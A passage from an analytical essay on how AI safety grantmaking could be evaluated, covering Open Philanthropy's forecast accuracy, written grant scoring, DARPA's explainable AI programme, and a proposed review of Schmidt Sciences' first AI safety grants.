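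The calibration error is small, so staff could improve their score very little by adjusting their confidence. They were weaker at resolution, scoring 0.037. They would get the same score by sorting events into two equal groups, with 69 per cent coming true in one and 31 per cent in the other. Prieto's colleague Muehlhauser suspected that resolution was low because staff spent only seconds or minutes on most forecasts. Improving it would mean researching each forecast, and Prieto was not sure that was worth the time.

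Staff did less well at the extremes. Events they rated more than 90 per cent likely happened only slightly more than half the time, although there were just eight of these. Events they rated 6 per cent likely on average happened 12 per cent of the time. A funder that backs long shots would find it useful to know whether it underrates them, but this second group may have contained only a few dozen forecasts.

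A bigger problem is that staff had not marked 45 per cent of the forecasts that had come due as true or false. If those forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.29 or worse, the overall score would be no better than the score from always forecasting 50 per cent. They might be no less accurate than the scored forecasts, since many were only waiting for a renewal decision. The person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and Prieto acknowledged that people might choose easy events or interpret ambiguous ones in their own favour.

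He also reported that three-quarters of the funder's focus areas did better than 0.25, but he did not name them, so readers cannot tell whether AI safety was one of them. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, has published a similar chart of 198 forecasts. It also shows many of the individual forecasts in its public table of grants, so readers can check what it was trying to predict.

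For Open Philanthropy there are only examples. Prieto quoted seven, and gave one more in slides for a workshop, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022):

| What the forecast was about | Examples |
|---|---|
| The grantee's staff or activities | Two postdoctoral researchers hired; analysts hired within three months; staff in two more European countries; about 100 advocates identified |
| Somebody's opinion of the grant | The funder will want to renew it; a trusted expert will think the work "very good" |
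| Events in the wider world | A trial that deliberately exposes volunteers to COVID-19; more than 20 new pledges to stop caging hens |

Only the last example includes a number of beneficiaries, 20 million hens. By Davis's definitions, a new hire is an update and not impact, so half of these forecasts would count at most as updates. A trusted expert's opinion is closer to what a funder of research wants to know, but it still has the weaknesses of expert reading that the MIRI reviews revealed.

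The Brier score therefore mainly measures how well staff predict what grantees will do, not whether the work reduces AI risk. About half of the forecasts covered two years or less, and only 13 per cent covered four years or more. All the scored forecasts came due before the release of ChatGPT and the large technical grants of 2025.

### A price on good careers

Coefficient Giving sometimes publishes numerical estimates of impact. In 2026 it invited applications from organisations that help people into careers with high social impact, in any of the causes it supports. In *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), it announced $13.1 million for 28 organisations and estimated that each dollar would create about $5,500 of social benefit. The estimate is an average weighted by grant size and covers about 85 per cent of the grants. Coefficient called the figures "early and uncertain".

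If the ratio held for all the grants, $13.1 million would produce about $72 billion in benefits. That is possible, since one person who changes a country's health policy can do enormous good. But the average could depend heavily on a few grants with very high estimates, and the announcement gives neither a range nor a median. The ratio is also a prediction, because the grantees had not yet spent the money.

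The estimate is only as reliable as the applicants' evidence about careers. Because applicants tracked their results in such different ways, one organisation could look better than another just by counting more generously. One of the new grants pays for better evidence by helping the ODI Fellowship, which places young economists in the governments of poorer countries, measure its long-term effects on careers and institutions.

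Coefficient Giving also published a forecast that was badly wrong. Staff had estimated a 25 per cent chance of more than 40 applications, and 474 arrived. A 25 per cent chance is not remote, but a total nearly 12 times the threshold suggests that staff had misjudged the size of the field, as Coefficient Giving itself concluded. It had also expected to give away only about $5 million.

Coefficient has published no comparable figure for its AI safety grants. A dollar estimate would require guessing how much each grant reduced the chance of a catastrophe, and that guess might be too uncertain to be useful. A count of additional researchers or of benchmarks in use would avoid this problem, and would be similar to the career changes per dollar that Coefficient used to judge many of the grants in this call.

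### The argument over written scoring

Jason Green-Lowe thinks AI safety funders should score every application against written criteria. He ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington that closed in 2025 after failing to win grants from Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. He then published some of the rejection letters and argued that these funders were choosing by intuition.

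In its letter, Open Philanthropy praised his group's policy ideas and called its lobbying record better than staff had first thought. But staff had doubts about the group's "political aptitudes", and its "counterfactual impact" did not meet an "especially high bar" for groups that lobby. Open Philanthropy did not define that bar or explain how the group had fallen short. Longview wrote that the group was doing good work but that Longview knew of more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard response.

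Open Philanthropy published six criteria for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness. It weighed them "holistically", and Green-Lowe could connect only three of them to anything in his letter. The Long-Term Future Fund went further by having its managers score each application from −5 to +5 and funding those whose average passed a threshold, which was at one time 2.9. But each manager gave only one overall score per application, and the managers had no agreed standard for what merited a given score, such as a 3.

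Green-Lowe bases his alternative on an earlier job helping about 30 American counties divide money among homelessness services. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised, and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. Everyone saw the scoring rules in advance and the scores afterwards. He would let grantmakers overrule the total if they explained why in writing. He estimated that half a per cent of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI governance, or about $600,000 a year, would pay for staff to design such a system.

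He has an interest in this, since he lost his funding and his organisation. He also believes that funders give far too much to research and too little to advocacy, and he hopes that formal scoring would correct this. His letters are good evidence of how little rejected applicants learn, but much weaker evidence of how funders made their decisions, because funders may write more for internal use than they send to applicants. Coefficient's investigators, for example, must make the case for a grant in writing before senior staff approve it.

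One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that applicants would game the targets. If a funder rewarded advocacy groups for meetings with congressional offices, the groups could arrange hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staff. Green-Lowe answered that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and that restaurants do not game hygiene inspections, because the easiest way to pass is to clean the kitchen. That works when the target is close to the goal, but nobody has a comparable checklist for influence in Congress, and judging the quality of a meeting brings back the subjective opinion that the points were meant to replace. The risk of gaming is a reason to keep the weights secret during a grant round, but a funder could still write them down and publish them later.

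Other grantmakers defended relying on judgement. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe that the fund had no universal criteria because it deliberately included people with different principles. Another had once suggested comparing projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, so a project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would count as 100 micro-dooms. He later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative guesses.

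Adding up points also misrepresents a grant's expected value, which is closer to the chance of success multiplied by the size of the benefit and by the share of that benefit that would not have happened anyway. Suppose a funder scores each of these out of ten. A project with 10, 10 and 0 gets 20 points and beats one with three sixes, which gets 18, even though the grant to the first project adds nothing because the whole benefit would have happened without it. The funder could multiply the scores instead, but then a small error in one of them would change the result a great deal.

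A third objection is that public verdicts harm grantees. Open Philanthropy's 2017 review and Sempere's evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund both left out grantees' names for this reason. When asked for data on outcomes, a manager at another charitable fund preferred to report totals, adding that grantees might be less candid if they expected their failures to be made public. This is a good argument against ranking grantees publicly, but Green-Lowe would have learned a lot from a private score.

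The greatest difficulty with his proposal, which he describes himself, is that funders in AI governance get almost no feedback on which grants worked, so they would be guessing at the weights and could not easily correct them. A county can see whether its points led it to services that housed more people, and change them if they did not. Written expectations would still have helped in his own case. He says he never knew how many meetings, press citations or edits to legislation funders expected from a $2 million budget. If one of them had told him in 2023, he could have turned the work down or changed his plans, and both sides could have checked in 2025 whether his group had fallen short.

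## Designing a review of a whole programme

Written expectations can help a funder judge a whole programme as well as a single grant. In 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, published a plan for measuring the success of its explainable AI programme before the work began. The programme was government-funded, but philanthropists can learn from both what its managers' accounts of it include and what they leave out.

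### What DARPA's managers reported

In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe a four-year effort, started in May 2017, to build AI systems that can give users reasons for their decisions. Eleven teams built systems for intelligence analysts searching large amounts of data and for people directing autonomous vehicles. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation and helped develop the evaluation measures.

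DARPA's 2016 plan was to assess whether users found the explanations clear and useful, understood the system, did their task better, trusted the system when they should, and could correct its mistakes. Teams were to test their systems with full, partial and no explanations, and against a standard system that could not produce explanations.

Turek reports in *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making* that about 12,700 people had taken part in user studies by July 2021. Users preferred systems that explained themselves, but explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, but the effort of interpreting them could make users do worse. Turek also gives results for individual methods, including one from Berkeley that raised a system's accuracy at identifying birds from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent, with smaller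 gains for dogs and aircraft.

These findings are more credible because they include limits as well as successes. But the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) names Turek as the project lead, so he was reporting on his own programme. The programme had an official independent evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory, but the laboratory is itself part of the US military, and Aha worked there. In the first phase, the teams also chose their own test problems and ran their own experiments.

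Turek's slides give individual results from only three universities, so readers can't tell how most of the 11 teams did. They also give no costs and no estimate of what would have happened without the programme. The control conditions show what explanations added for users, but not what DARPA's money added to the field. Gunning and Aha note that research on explainability was already growing and that several large AI conferences had held workshops on it. Some of the programme's methods might therefore have appeared anyway.

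### Two AI safety programmes

Schmidt Sciences, a non-profit that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024, announced its first AI safety grants in February 2025. *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (Schmidt Sciences, 2025) describes 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. The main goal was to develop practical methods for testing large language models, to make them less likely to cause harm, make errors or be misused. Schmidt Sciences also wanted to draw more university researchers into the field. The announcement links to a list of the winners, but does not give the number of applicants, the selection criteria or a measure of success.

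Schmidt Sciences has published more about how it follows up its newer grants. It pays for large projects one year at a time, according to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Each further payment depends on progress towards the goals in the team's proposal, and teams submit a narrative and financial report every year. If the first round works the same way, Schmidt already has much of what a reviewer would need.

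The AI Safety Fund has the narrower purpose of supporting independent research on the risks of the most advanced models. It started in October 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropists including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. The four companies set up the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that now runs the fund. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients and the second gave over $5.2 million to 11.

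The AI Safety Fund has published more about how it chooses grantees than Schmidt did in its launch announcement. It invited particular researchers to apply for the first round, then opened the second to everyone. Its *RFP* (2024) for cybersecurity projects lists eight criteria, including likely impact, feasibility and a plan for getting feedback from other researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the 11 winners came from over 100 proposals.

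In April 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* promised that research outcomes would appear on the fund's website. The annual report describes outcomes from two recipients. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, produced the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on solving practical problems in virus research. Nemesys Insights produced about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models could help with bacterial weapons. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* said that the bacterial set would be released after a review of whether publishing it was dangerous, but it was still unreleased when the annual report came out. The report does not describe what the other ten recipients produced. SecureBio and Nemesys both won grants again in the second round.

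### A review of Schmidt's first round, step by step

Outsiders could start a review of the Schmidt programme, but they could not finish one without its records:

| Step | What public data allow |
|---|---|
| Fix the measures | Possible for the programme's general aims; the goals of each project are in its proposal |
| List every output, including failures | Partly, from the list of winners, university pages and papers |
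| Have experts read a sample blind | Possible for published work, but not for a comparison with rejected applicants |
| Look for evidence of use | Partly, from system cards, public code and government test reports |
| Follow up rejected proposals | Not possible |
| Work out the cost | Only the total of the grants |
| Set a date for the verdict | Possible |

The grants have already been made, but an evaluator can still choose the measures before looking at the results. One measure, based on Schmidt's main goal, is how many projects produced a testing method that someone outside the team has used. Another is whether each team did what it had proposed. Because a few projects may account for most of the value, the evaluator should also commit to investigating the three strongest in depth, and say in advance how to choose them.

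Newer projects can set their measures sooner. UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* describes one that aims to remove sensitive knowledge from an AI model's reasoning as well as its final answers. The team could state now which test it will use and what score would count as success.

The inventory would have a row for each of the 27 projects, including any that produced nothing. University announcements are a good place to start. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025), for example, covers two projects at the University of Illinois. But universities rarely announce failures, and Sempere found very little information on a quarter of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants when searching for their results. If outcomes were unknown for the same share of these projects, about seven, the success rate would be uncertain by 26 percentage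 points. Schmidt's annual reports could remove most of that uncertainty.

The inventory should also record what each researcher was working on before the grant. Zico Kolter's project includes work on when attacks developed for one AI model also succeed against others. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter joins new 10M AI Safety Science program*, he had already published research in 2023 on bypassing the safeguards of several chatbots. Funding a proven line of research can be a good use of money, but an evaluator would need to ask what the grant let him do that he could not have done otherwise.

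For the blind reading, each team would nominate its best paper or tool. The evaluator would mix these 27 with 27 that unsuccessful finalists had nominated, remove the names and acknowledgements, and give each to two specialists. Some specialists will recognise the work anyway, so the evaluator would ask them to say when they do and check whether their ratings differ. If each reading takes four hours and costs $150 an hour (both figures are invented), the 108 readings would take 432 hours and cost about $65,000, or 0.65 per cent of the grants.

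Even this would detect only a large difference between the two groups. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the gap in average ratings would have to be:

$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{27}} \approx 0.76 \text{ standard deviations}$$

With a gap that big, readers would rate a typical funded project's best work above about 78 per cent of the unfunded work. Their written comments may therefore be more useful than the average scores, particularly for finding the strongest projects.

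Evidence of use should come from the users as well as the grantees. An evaluator could ask each company or government tester that ran a method what it did with the results and what it would have used instead. The second question matters because companies often have their own tests.

Following up rejected proposals would show how often similar work went ahead without Schmidt's money. There are too few projects for a regression discontinuity, but a simple count would still help. Suppose that 12 of 27 narrowly rejected projects found other funding and went ahead in much the same form. If the same share of the winners would have done so, then Schmidt's money added 15 projects, at a cost of:

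$$\frac{\$10\text{ million}}{27 - 12} \approx \$667{,}000 \text{ per additional project}$$

With so few projects, chance alone means the cost could be anywhere from roughly $500,000 to $1 million. The true cost could be higher still, because the winners were presumably stronger and might have found other funding more easily.

The $10 million also leaves out some of the programme's costs. The Center for AI Safety provided grantees with computing, OpenAI gave them access to models, and Schmidt's own staff had to run the programme. The figure also excludes the time applicants spent writing proposals. Schmidt's announcement does not give the number of applicants, but the AI Safety Fund, which received 100 proposals for 11 grants, indicates the scale. If each proposal took 40 hours to write, those applicants spent two working years in total.

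Finally, the evaluator needs to decide when to report. Schmidt's 2026 call offers funding for about three years. If the first round lasts as long, its projects will end in early 2028, and a final report could follow a year later. An interim report in early 2027 could cover outputs and use. The interim report matters because a benchmark can quickly stop being useful, as Cybench did within 18 months. An evaluator who looked only in 2029 might wrongly conclude that nobody had wanted a benchmark that had been very useful.

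Schmidt should also say, before the review starts, how it would use the findings. For example, if most of the rejected projects went ahead without its money, it could give more weight in the next round to work that no university or company would otherwise support.

### The funder, a hired evaluator or a standing body

Schmidt has the proposals, the reports, the rejected applicants' names and staff who know the projects, so it could carry out the review itself. The drawback is that funders have little reason to publish criticism of their own choices. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public estimates of what AI safety charities achieve. Manifund's Austin Chen replied that Open Philanthropy and Longview would "get funded either way", and that publishing exposed them to criticism. Schmidt is in the same position, since its money comes from its founders.

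An outside evaluator would have less at stake, and Schmidt could share its records with them in confidence. This need not be expensive. Arb assessed AI Safety Camp for $10,000, though a review with blind readings would cost far more. An evaluator who hopes for more work from the funder still has a reason to report favourably, so the contract should guarantee that the results are published and prevent the funder from changing the measures later.

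Readers who know the subject and have no ties to the programme would be harder to find. Kolter and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known first-round grantees, also advise a UK-led research fund that Schmidt joined in 2025, according to Schmidt Sciences (2025). Many other obvious experts will have applied for Schmidt's money, or will want to. Experts' time is also scarce, and some could be choosing new grants instead. But 432 hours is about a fifth of one person's working year, and the evaluator could divide it among 20 people.

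The AI Safety Fund has a greater need for an outside evaluator. Its 2024 call for proposals stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that proposals could be critical of them. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund then. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, whose board consists of executives from AI companies, took over. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* still describes the research as independent. Grantees may well have complete freedom, but the companies whose models they study now have a say in running the fund, which makes the fund's own verdict on the results less convincing.

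A standing body independent of all the funders could choose which programmes to review and apply the same measures to each. People in the field often call this idea a "GiveWell for AI safety". Kidd of MATS has said he would fund such a body if MATS did not have an obvious conflict of interest.

Several people have tried parts of this. *GiveWell for AI safety lessons learned in a week* describes an attempt for Manifund, taking about 20 hours, to compare the cost-effectiveness of donations to AI safety organisations. It produced a list of 13 organisations that work on making highly advanced AI safe. Six were publicly seeking donations, but the author did not know how to rank them. Larks spent much longer on yearly reviews of the field, and wrote in a reply to *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (Eevee, 2023) that they had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful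 work". It was never clear how many people the reviews helped, though some donors said they had benefited, sometimes years later.

Another reader who replied to Eevee suggested that charity evaluators work best under four conditions: the charities have a track record, their work stays much the same for a few years, the field does not change too quickly, and the best charities need more money. AI safety often meets none of these conditions, but they mainly matter for recommending where to donate next. A review of Schmidt's first round would cover past work, so it would not have to stay valid for years, only be finished in time to inform a later round.

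Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, told Trazzi that speed was one of the main obstacles. She recalled that a study GiveWell relied on had taken eight years, while a line of AI safety research can go out of fashion within a few years. She also thought too few small and medium-sized donors would act on the estimates. People who expect advanced AI very soon may think a verdict in 2029 would come too late to matter.

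That is a good reason to write interim reports, but a weak reason not to review at all. Manifund expects Schmidt to give $20 million in 2026. If the whole review cost $150,000, it would pay for itself by helping Schmidt make a later round of that size 0.75 per cent more valuable. One funder acting on the findings would be enough, even if no small donor read them. If no funder intended to act on them, even a good review would have little value.

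A review would also take up grantees' time. Schmidt prefers gifts to formal grants, partly because gifts involve less administration, and a long questionnaire would undo some of that benefit. Reusing the annual reports and adding one nomination and a one-hour interview would be reasonable for a project that received $370,000, but excessive for a grant like Neuronpedia's first $2,500.

A hired evaluator with full access to Schmidt's records is the best choice for this first round. A standing body would have to negotiate for the same records, and would need steady funding from people other than the funders it reviewed. In 2023, a researcher who had taken early steps towards creating such a body reported that a lack of interest from funders was slowing the work. But in the same discussion, Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, said he would love to pay for such a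 project if someone could do it well. A few good reviews of single programmes would show whether anyone could do that work well.

### Publishing estimates and sharing data

Funders could help outside evaluators immediately by publishing the cost-effectiveness estimates they already make. Longview uses them in its advice to donors, and Coefficient Giving has presumably made some for its largest grants. *GiveWell for AI safety lessons learned in a week* explains why the lack of published estimates matters to smaller donors. When large funders have not supported a project, others may suspect that something is wrong with it, but they cannot tell whether the funders found a serious flaw, had a different view of the problem or never looked at it.

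Larsen showed what such estimates might look like in his reply to Eevee. He used micro-dooms (one-in-a-million reductions in risk). For a campaign to regulate the training of the most advanced AI models, he guessed a 4 per cent chance of success and a benefit, if it succeeded, of one percentage point less risk:

$$0.04 \times 0.01 = 0.0004 = 400 \text{ micro-dooms}$$

For a year of research by an average MATS fellow, he supposed that solving alignment was half of what was needed to avoid catastrophe, and that about 3,000 years of work by researchers had so far solved 1 per cent of it:

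$$0.5 \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{3{,}000} \approx 1.7 \text{ micro-dooms}$$

Larsen called both estimates terrible, but better than nothing. They are useful mainly because readers can see which parts they disagree with. He noted that a badly designed law could raise the risk by five points instead of lowering it by one. If those were the only two possible results, the campaign would do harm on average if the chance of a bad law were above one in six. Someone who knows more about legislation than Larsen could then argue about that chance, which they couldn't do if he had published only a ranking.

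Another participant objected that a single final number would mislead donors who knew less about the subject. The AI researcher Neel Nanda, replying to Trazzi, suggested stating the assumptions first and then estimating what an extra million dollars would do under those assumptions. Funders could publish their estimates in that form, with the date and the main inputs but without the names of small grantees. They could also wait a year so that the estimates did not affect a grantee's current fundraising. Rough figures need not stay private, since Coefficient has already published a dollar estimate for its careers grants.

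Evaluators would also benefit if programmes kept a shared register of the grants behind each output. Open Philanthropy funded a hacking benchmark at the University of Illinois, Schmidt chose two projects there, and the AI Safety Fund chose one on the cybersecurity risks of AI agents. If several of these grants supported the same paper, each funder could count it as a separate success. With a register, an evaluator could count the paper once and divide the credit among the funders.

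For training programmes, Thomas-Walters pointed to Talent Commons, a database under construction that will hold information about participants and job applicants who agree to share it. It could help several fellowships run a joint follow-up.

Rejected research proposals are usually the hardest records to get, but a new platform, grantmaking.ai, makes many of them public from the start. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a plan to publish open data on AI safety funding and let reviewers build a public record of their opinions. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* says that most applications to the first round are public, and that $100,000 of the $1 million will go to the best commenters to give away as grants. The platform is not independent of the funders, since Manifund distributes the money and Chen advises the platform. But anyone could save the list of applicants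 now and check in two years which of the rejected projects had gone ahead.
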